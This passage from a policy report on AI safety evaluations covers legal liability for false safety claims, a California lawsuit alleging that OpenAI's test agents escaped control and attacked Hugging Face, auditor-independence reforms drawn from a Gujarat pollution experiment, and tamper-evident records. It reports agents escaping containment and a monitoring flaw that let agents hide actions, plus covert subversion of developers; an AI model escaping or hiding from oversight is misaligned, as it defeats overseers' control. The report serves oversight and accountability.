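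A developer must meet both parts of this exception, so in practice the ban covers lies as well as honest but negligent errors. The law doesn't specify who must prove that the exception applies, but California courts usually place that burden on the party claiming an exception. If they did so here, an accused developer would be worse off than an accused researcher, who doesn't have to prove honest error.

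The ban is narrow in other ways. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about a biological weapons test could fall within this definition, while one about everyday medical advice probably wouldn't. The penalty provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, covers only large developers. A smaller company that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no penalty under that provision.

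Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the amendments included the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature first passed prohibited large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law. Under the amended Act, a false statement can be a violation even if the developer did not know it was false, but the developer can defend itself by showing good faith and reasonableness. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

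Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, for "intentionally or negligently" breaking the rules that apply to it. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

A company can't necessarily avoid a fine by blaming a junior employee. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach by people acting on its behalf, even if no manager took part or knew. If courts read Article 101 the same way, the Commission won't have to find one person who both knew the truth and made the false statement.

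### Consumer protection and the suit against OpenAI

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state only has to show that it would probably deceive members of the public. It doesn't have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or that anyone relied on it. However, judges consider how wilful the misconduct was when they set the penalty.

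At the maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, 400 violations would reach SB 53's $1 million. Courts sometimes count every deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

| Law | State of mind | Burden of proof | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, in a private suit | Intent or, in the appeals courts, recklessness | Investors must pass *Tellabs*, then prove fraud more likely than not | Damages for investors' losses |
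| SB 53 | None, but good faith and reasonableness excuse a false statement | The Attorney General proves the violation, and the developer probably has to prove the exception | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Article 101 | Intent or negligence | The European Commission proves the breach | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
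| Unfair Competition Law | None | The Attorney General proves that the practice would probably deceive the public | $2,500 per violation, as well as repayment |

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The case arose after agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. It concerns what OpenAI told the public about how it ran tests, rather than a false test score.

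According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it conducted experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in secure environments they couldn't break out of. The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that it couldn't contain its models.

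The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning may be reckless, while missing one may be negligent or just unlucky. That difference could decide a securities fraud case. California doesn't have to establish which happened to prove that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, but a judge would probably impose a higher penalty if the company had ignored the signs.

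The state must still show exactly what OpenAI claimed and how its practice differed at the time. Investigators can check a claim of "constant oversight" against monitoring records. "Robust monitoring" is vaguer, and OpenAI could argue that no reasonable customer would take it as a promise that nothing would escape. The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief failures that the monitoring caught, which wouldn't show that an earlier assurance was false.

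The nuisance claim concerns the testing itself. California argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. It wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to tie each statement to a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI can't defeat the claim just by showing that it was careful and sincere.

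OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint accuses it of stonewalling. His quoted remarks don't address whether the earlier assurances were accurate.

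The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. On 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

A state can also bring several kinds of claim at once, in case it fails to prove intent. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* describes a suit over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. The suit combines claims of fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and unfair trade practices, so Florida could lose on fraud and still win on the others. In response to similar suits by eight states, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT.

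### One mistake under each law

Suppose a large AI developer publishes a system card on 1 March 2027 stating that its new model passed every test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The model failed one, but an employee misread the results file and left that test out. On 1 June, a colleague notices the mistake and tells the head of safety, who decides not to correct the card until the next model is ready.

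**Securities fraud.** The company isn't liable in March, because the employee made an honest or, at worst, careless mistake. Liability could begin on 1 June. Some federal appeals courts recognise a duty to correct a statement that a company later learns was false when it was made. Elsewhere, investors would probably have to point to a new false statement, such as a repeat of the claim in a share offering. Investors would also have to show that they traded shares and lost money because of the falsehood. An investor who bought in April would have a much weaker case than one who bought in July.

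Under SB 53, the company could be liable from 1 March, depending on how carefully it prepared the card. If a second person compared the card with the original results and made an understandable mistake, the statement was probably reasonable. It would be hard to call it reasonable if one employee had compiled the biological weapons section and nobody had checked it.

It is less clear what changes in June. The exception depends on whether the company *made* the statement in good faith, and the false-statement rule does not explicitly require the company to correct it. The company could argue that it made the statement only once, in March. The Attorney General could reply that the company makes the statement again every day it presents the card as its current safety report. If the company repeats the claim in a new document, it can no longer rely on good faith.

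The developer may also have broken a different part of SB 53 on 1 March, even if it was careful. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the rule on false statements, so it doesn't excuse failing to publish the required summary. The developer could respond that a summary doesn't have to mention every test, which is a fair point about minor tests but not about the only one the model failed.

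The RAISE Act's false-statement rule should lead to much the same result as California's. Under the version with "knowingly", the company would not have been liable before June.

Under Article 101, the company's liability depends on what it wrote in its technical documentation, because the AI Act doesn't make every mistake in a public system card an offence. Providers must keep up-to-date documentation for the authorities, including evaluation results. If the misread result went into those documents through carelessness, the company could be liable in March. After 1 June, it would struggle to deny that it was at least negligent. But if the documents recorded the failed test correctly and only the public card was wrong, Article 101 might not apply.

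**Consumer protection.** Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the company is liable from 1 March if the card would probably deceive the public about something that matters to them, even if the employee was honest. Leaving the card uncorrected after 1 June would make the misconduct look wilful and could add violations, so the penalty would probably be larger.

The head of safety's decision in June would be manipulation if the aim was to keep readers believing the false result. Forgetting about the message in a busy week would have been careless but not manipulative. To prove fraud, investors would need evidence of which of these happened, but California could win its consumer case without that evidence.

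### Whether liability without intent helps

Supporters of liability without intent can argue that investigators rarely find good evidence of what people knew. If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, managers also have a reason to avoid learning about mistakes. The head of safety in the example would have faced less legal risk without the colleague's message. If a company is also liable for careless mistakes, ignorance protects it less and it has more reason to check.

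The strength of that reason depends on the details of the rule. Suppose a careful check costs $45,000 and cuts the chance of a materially false card from 10% to 2%. The state discovers half of the false cards and recovers $1 million for each. If the company is liable whether or not it was careful, the check reduces its expected penalties by 8% × 0.5 × $1 million, or $40,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. If the law has an exception like SB 53's and a court would accept the check as reasonable care, the check removes the whole expected penalty of $50,000, and the same company would do it.

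An exception for careful companies can therefore encourage more care than a stricter rule, but only if courts can tell what reasonable care is. They may find this difficult, because developers know far more about AI evaluation than judges do. A court might accept a brief check because other companies do no better. Holding developers liable regardless of care avoids this problem, because it gives them a reason to take any precaution that costs less than it saves.

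The main objection is that companies will publish less. A developer that describes twelve tests has more chances to make a mistake than one that describes three. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments and results, but it only encourages further disclosure. A nervous legal department would probably cut the optional details first, including details of method that outsiders need to judge a result.

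Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that penalties for false statements made in bad faith do more good than harm as long as companies must also disclose enough detail about catastrophic risk. Someone also said that companies already have reasons to avoid the subject, and another commenter replied that incentives can always get stronger.

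Nike's experience gives some support to the worry that legal risk will silence companies. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's consumer laws could apply to Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report and blamed the ruling. Nike was still fighting the case, so it had an interest in showing that the ruling was harmful. After a settlement, it resumed reporting in 2005 and published a list of its suppliers' factories.

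The suit against OpenAI could also make other developers wary of disclosing incidents, because California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In September, OpenAI had promised to err on the side of transparency about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But disclosing less has risks too. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena, and the complaint criticises the company for how little it handed over. Reuters adds that independent researchers discovered some incidents before the companies disclosed them.

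Lawmakers could get companies to disclose more by requiring more detail in system cards and reducing penalties for those that correct mistakes promptly. If the developer in the example had corrected its card on 2 June, a court applying the Unfair Competition Law could already have considered the correction. A guaranteed reduction would give the head of safety a clearer reason to act on the colleague's message. But if a prompt correction removed the penalty entirely, a company could skip the check in March and wait for someone else to find the mistake.

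## Who chooses, pays and inspects the evaluator

Courts can penalise a false safety result only after someone has published it. Governments and funders could act earlier by changing who picks the evaluator, who pays and who checks the work. Economists tested such changes on pollution auditors in India, and measured both how honestly the auditors reported and how much pollution there was.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

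Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict because an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

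Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area studied, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the pollution board. They took 473 plants and changed the rules for about half of them, chosen at random:

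- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which didn't audit plants of this kind themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
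- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants audited under the ordinary rules. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors at these plants reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while 59% of the back-checks were above it.

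A cluster just below a limit can arise without cheating, if plants clean up only as much as they have to or officials set the limit at a level most plants can meet. Either would have produced the same cluster in the back-checks, which didn't show one. The back-checks also found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. Perhaps the auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit to avoid the work of measuring, even when the true figure would have pleased the client. Copying papers at BF Borgers saved work in the same way.

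Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors choosing to join the scheme can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

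The role of unconscious bias in auditing is disputed, but much of the false reporting here was probably deliberate, because an auditor who never takes a reading can't be misjudging it. The same firms changed their behaviour quickly when their incentives changed.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and part of it reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, the reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

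The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. If AI developers respond the same way, honest evaluations will change their conduct mainly where a bad result has consequences. The Belfer Center found no documented company response to 86% of serious findings, which suggests that AI developers often face few consequences.

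### A package of reforms

The experiment tested the changes as a bundle, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors can pocket the higher pay or pass some of it to the client. Even with back-checks, auditors will want a reputation for leniency if plants hire them. Assigning auditors to plants won't help much if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

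Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but the bonus was not randomised, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump.

Gujarat later adopted part of the package. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, under the 2015 guidelines software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor an official can choose. Someone double-checks the auditors' work, and each plant pays a fixed amount for its audit.

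*The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), a blog post, objects that a weak public body could not sustain the effort of managing back-checks on top of the audits. Its author would have preferred a test of simpler, one-level audits. Gujarat's decision to require double-checking partly answers this objection, since officials there evidently thought it practical. But adopting a rule is easier than enforcing it for years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

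They estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. These figures are mostly uncertain and depend on how much harm the pollution does.

### What may not carry over to AI

A second team in Gujarat could repeat a measurement by putting the same kind of instrument in the same chimney, but AI evaluators have no comparable instrument for measuring a model's ability to help make a weapon. Two honest teams with different tools may get very different scores, and the lower score may only reflect weak elicitation.

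That makes the accuracy bonus risky to copy. In Gujarat, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-checks:

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-checks

They then averaged these differences into a single score. If an auditor reported 100 units, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, d would be −1. Suppose an AI evaluator gives a model better tools and gets it to complete 60% of a set of biology tasks, while an ordinary back-checker gets it to complete only 30%. Under the Gujarat formula, the better evaluator would look inaccurate and lose money. Evaluators would soon learn to use the same methods as everyone else. An inspector could avoid this by following the evaluator's records to try to reproduce the 60%, instead of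 rewarding agreement between separate attempts.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same standard job. AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and a team that specialises in biology can't easily take over a hacking test. If only two teams can do a job, assigning one of them at random changes little.

A third difference is legal. A plant in Gujarat risked closure if it didn't file an audit, so it couldn't simply refuse an auditor it disliked. Most AI developers can still turn away an outside evaluator, so an assigned evaluator would need a legal or contractual right of access.

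### Five ways to make evaluators more independent

The main proposals for AI differ in which kinds of wrong result they address.

| Arrangement | Accommodation | Manipulation | Honest error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Reduces fear of losing income | Little effect alone | Helps if it pays for longer tests | A levy and a body to run it |
| Assignment by a third party | Stops developers from picking lenient evaluators | Makes collusion harder to arrange | Little effect, and new teams may make mistakes | Time to learn each developer's systems |
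| Rotation | Weakens long relationships | A successor may find what someone hid | A successor may find old mistakes | Repeated learning by scarce experts |
| Limits on shares and job moves | Removes some personal motives | Removes some motives to cheat | None, and may exclude experts | A smaller pool of staff |
| Inspection | Can reveal a consistent lean | Can expose forged or missing work | Can catch faulty methods | Repeating part of the work |

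**A common fund.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. At the 2025 spending levels they cite, a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each top company. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Even a $10 million contribution would pay for at least 16 such audits, so a shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than funding.

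Evaluators depend on developers for more than fees. METR, for example, receives free use of models. Adan and colleagues treat such credits as only partial control over resources, because the provider can withdraw them, whereas a philanthropic grant is secure for its term. In the African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data or model access never achieved more than partial independence. A common fund would therefore do more good if it bought computing power as well as staff time.

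The companies might still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a developer unhappy with its evaluations could threaten to leave. A fixed percentage set by law would remove that threat.

**Assignment by a third party** directly addresses shopping for a favourable evaluator. If one evaluator in five is lenient and developers know which one, a developer that can choose will get the lenient one every time, compared with a fifth of the time under random assignment. Assignment also changes whom the evaluator works for. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a flat fee still favoured their own client, so changing the pay without changing the client may leave much of the bias in place.

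The disadvantage of changing evaluators is that their knowledge of the developer is lost. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator might need weeks to understand a developer's internal tools, so a two- or three-year term may make more sense than a new team for every model.

**Rotation** has a weak record when used alone. Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years, and the auditors still falsified readings. A plant could replace one lenient firm with another, so firms had a reason to stay lenient to win the next plant's business. Koivula and Tlaie would combine rotation with a fund that selects the evaluator, so leniency would no longer win a firm business. Listed companies in the United Kingdom must change auditors periodically. In the United States, three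 former heads of the SEC testified in favour of such a rule after the Enron scandal, but Congress didn't adopt it.

**Limits on shares and job moves** address what evaluators personally stand to gain. Many people who understand advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and an evaluator may hope to work for one later. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

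Some of these limits are hard to apply. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, and anyone with a pension may own a little of a developer through an index fund. Rules against depending on a single client are difficult too. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees coming from one client. An AI evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% from each, and there are few leading developers it could take on as clients.

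**Inspection of the auditors** is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. In 2002, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would set standards subject to government approval, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who fail. Its inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

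If an inspector had someone repeat a random 20% of audits that cost $1 million each, this would add an average of about $200,000 per audit. But spot checks would deter AI evaluators less than they deterred Gujarat's auditors, because AI evaluators do far fewer audits than those auditors took readings. If an evaluator did three audits in a year and rigged them all, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) that none was repeated. To bring that below 10%, the inspector would have to have about 54% of audits repeated.

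Inspection also doesn't catch everything. The PCAOB had existed for almost two decades when BF Borgers began the audits at issue in the SEC's case.

### AEF-1 and disclosure by evaluators

Until such a body exists, evaluators can at least describe the conditions they worked under. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about who did the work, what it covered, what access they had, any limits on publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

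According to Adan and colleagues, the standard expects the evaluator to have at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. The evaluator should decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. Payment must not depend on what the evaluator finds.

SecureBio made this kind of disclosure when it reported that its test of Astra had been shortened. Readers could treat a reassuring result with suitable caution, but SecureBio still had no more time for testing.

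AEF-1 can reveal accommodation by showing the pressures on an evaluator, and it can expose an obvious source of error such as a short test. It's less useful against manipulation, because an evaluator could lie on the form, or the developer could hide something the evaluator would otherwise disclose.

### How much an audit takes on trust

Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer may receive false information. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an audit guards against false information.

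| Level | What auditors can examine | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, with some documents and interviews | Most of the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Key systems, samples of test logs, safety documents and decision records, over months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
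| 3: high | All models and any internal process, with monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, with surprise inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

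Suppose a developer runs a safety test ten times, fails nine and publishes only the pass. At level 1, auditors might accept the developer's statement that the published run was typical. At level 2, they would examine a sample of the test logs and repeat some of the developer's evaluations, so they would have a good chance of finding the failures. They would probably miss the failures if the developer had deleted the logs or run the tests on a system it never mentioned.

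Auditors at level 3 could compare the company's account with records of its computing use and notice a large unexplained amount. The company might still hide this use by tampering with the monitoring. Level 4 aims to prevent that with hardware checks, several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, and rewards for employees who report hidden computing. Level 4 is the only level at which Brundage and colleagues claim that auditors could rule out material deception by the company. They borrow the idea from arms control, where inspectors assume that a country may try hard to cheat.

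Levels 1 and 2 are therefore better at finding error and carelessness than fraud. They are still useful, because many of the wrong results documented in 2026 were mistakes. But readers may see the word "audit" and assume someone has checked for lying. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, which would warn readers what the auditors hadn't tried to rule out.

They considered level 1 achievable at the time of writing and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They suggested that the higher levels could follow in early and late 2027 at best, and only if large investments began soon. They called level 4 infeasible at the time.

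The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. A level 1 auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, it should also draw its income from several sources and observe waiting periods for staff who change jobs. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay, so the highest forms of assurance depend on creating something like a common fund.

### What a legal duty to hire an auditor would achieve

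In autumn 2026, an NPR report on AI evaluators found no law in force that required outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Two California measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern AI auditors and the private bodies that would verify developers' safety.

A law requiring outside evaluations would stop developers from turning evaluators away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require these evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If the law didn't specify their extent, a developer could comply with a short test on a narrow question.

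In Gujarat, a court required annual audits, the pollution board certified the auditors and the rules threatened severe penalties, but plants still chose and paid their auditors. The law guaranteed auditors a steady supply of customers who wanted lenient reports. An AI audit law could have the same effect unless it also covers who selects the auditor, where the fee comes from, what level of assurance the audit must reach and whether anyone rechecks it.

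Governments could start with their own purchases. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require an audit at a stated level before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would burden the industry less than a general mandate, but it wouldn't reach developers that don't sell to governments.

### Whether strict rules would exclude the experts

The people best able to evaluate an advanced model have often worked for the company that built it, or have friends who do. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. A rule that excluded all of them might leave auditors who are less likely to accommodate a company but more likely to miss an obvious fault through honest error.

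The rules can differ between members of a team. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee of a developer work on a narrow technical task while someone with no ties to the developer leads the audit. A former engineer could explain how the company's test logs work and leave the lead auditor to decide what they show. The arrangement fails if the lead merely signs what the engineer has written. Requiring leads to sign their findings personally may help, since research on financial auditing suggests that this improves audits.

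Universities could also supply people. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can act as evaluators too. Gujarat used engineering colleges for its back-checks, partly because they had the skills but no stake in that market. Academics may have conflicts of interest, such as research grants or job offers from AI companies, and they'd need training and secure access. Still, repeating part of someone else's evaluation would be easier for them than running a full audit at short notice.

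Because so few people are qualified, it makes sense to be strictest about the people who choose the evaluator, lead the audit or inspect it, and more flexible about the specialists who advise them.

### Whether the inspector can stay independent

A public inspector may come to serve the companies it oversees, or the government that appoints it. Gujarat's pollution board could strike off dishonest auditors, but it believed their reports were useless and gave most of the reports only a formal review. *The plumbing of third party audits* gives several likely reasons the board tolerated this: the court was satisfied as long as reports arrived, a better system would have meant more work and expense, polluting industries wanted no change, and the state cared more about growth and jobs.

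An AI inspector could face the same pressures, along with national rivalry. A government that sees its AI companies as a strategic asset may not want its inspector to report that the companies' audits are worthless. It might prefer the inspector to find fault with a foreign rival, as critics accused CAISI of doing in its evaluation of DeepSeek. A captured inspector could be worse than none, because its approval would make weak audits look sound.

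Brundage and colleagues propose guarding against this by funding the inspecting body from several sources and drawing much of its board from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members. That would make it harder for any one country to control the body, though disagreements between governments might also prevent it from acting.

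Even an imperfect inspector is useful. If it may repeat an evaluator's tests, a developer has to influence two organisations instead of one, and an evaluator that gives in risks its licence. This benefit disappears if the same ministry or industry group controls both the evaluator and the inspector. Publishing which audits the inspector repeated, how it chose them and what it found would at least let outsiders notice if it stopped checking.

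## Access, records and the right to publish

An inspector can repeat a test two years later and find that the original result was wrong, but needs records from the original test to find out why. The public will learn the reason only if the evaluator is free to publish it. Evaluators and developers mostly settle record-keeping and publication rights before testing starts, when they agree the terms of access.

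### Records that preserve the cause of an error

The most useful record is a dated plan written before the first run. It should specify the model version, the tasks, the tools, the number of runs, the rule for a success and the score that would count as worrying. Without such a plan, a team that dislikes its result can try another way of scoring. Suppose a biology test can be scored in six defensible ways, each with a 20% chance of putting a dangerous model below the worrying score. A team that commits to one in advance has a 20% chance of missing the danger, but a team that tries all six and reports the most reassuring result has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) if the six are independent. Real scoring rules overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

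The team can still change the plan. If it files each change with a date and a reason, an investigator can see whether the change came before or after the scores. People's memories of the order are unreliable, and a manipulator would have a strong motive to lie about it.

Red-teaming is harder to plan, because testers have to follow whatever looks promising. Here the plan can fix the questions and the stopping rule and leave the methods open. Apollo Research has published its questions for its pilot at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

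- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If Apollo's reports cover only three of these, readers will know what to ask about.

A complete run log lists every run, including the ones that crashed, with its time, settings, model version and outcome. In the earlier case of one pass and nine failures, it would show whether a server fault had really spoiled the nine. The log also has to resist tampering, and there is a cheap way to achieve this. Each entry gets a hash that depends on both the entry and the hash before it:

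hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

where H is the program that calculates the hash. If someone deletes the fourth run, the hashes from the fifth run onwards no longer fit. That person could recalculate them all, so the evaluator should send the latest hash to an outsider every evening. A rewritten log then won't match the outsider's copy.

This protects only what reaches the log. Someone could run a test on a machine that isn't connected to it, and the tested model might interfere too. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a flaw that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI in summer 2026, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A model could therefore cause missing entries without any person intending it. In October, METR argued that companies should treat such monitoring tools as security-critical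 infrastructure.

A log gives only an outline of what happened, so investigators also need the full transcripts, the grading program, the model itself and the messages people sent about the test. These are easy to lose or leave out. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Such gaps could have come from a hurried export or from someone choosing what to hand over. A written rule on what the developer keeps, and for how long, would make it easier to tell which.

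The report needs a dated history as well. METR and Redwood say they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that they stand by its findings. Edits for clarity are normal, but edits to emphasis and tone affect what readers take away. If the evaluator kept each draft and the developer's comments on it, an inspector could check whether, for example, "the agents attacked" had become "the agents interacted with", and who asked for the change.

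These records are most useful when an investigator reads them together. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model couldn't plan a laboratory procedure, but the model later turns out to be able to. The evaluation plan called for five runs with a search tool, and the log shows that the tool crashed in all five. If nobody mentioned the crashes in the messages, the cause was probably an honest or careless mistake. If instead the tool worked and the model succeeded twice, but the evaluator adopted a stricter definition of success in the second draft of the report, the day after a call with the developer, honest error is much less likely. The investigator may then be able to tell from the messages around that call whether the evaluator was persuaded by an argument for the new definition or knew that it would mislead readers.

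### From confidentiality to a right to publish

At first, outside evaluators had very little freedom to share their findings. METR said it did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, so it asked people not to call the work an audit.

By 2025, evaluators could publish more, although developers often reviewed the text. When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed them: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check this, but they know what kind of material is missing. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025),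 Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could judge whether the cuts hid anything important.

The agreements behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in spring 2026 gave the companies no right to approve the report as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement but noted that any company could still leave the project silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its non-public information. If five companies joined such a project and the one with the worst results left, readers would see only the four better results and would not know that a fifth company had taken part.

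### Three arrangements compared

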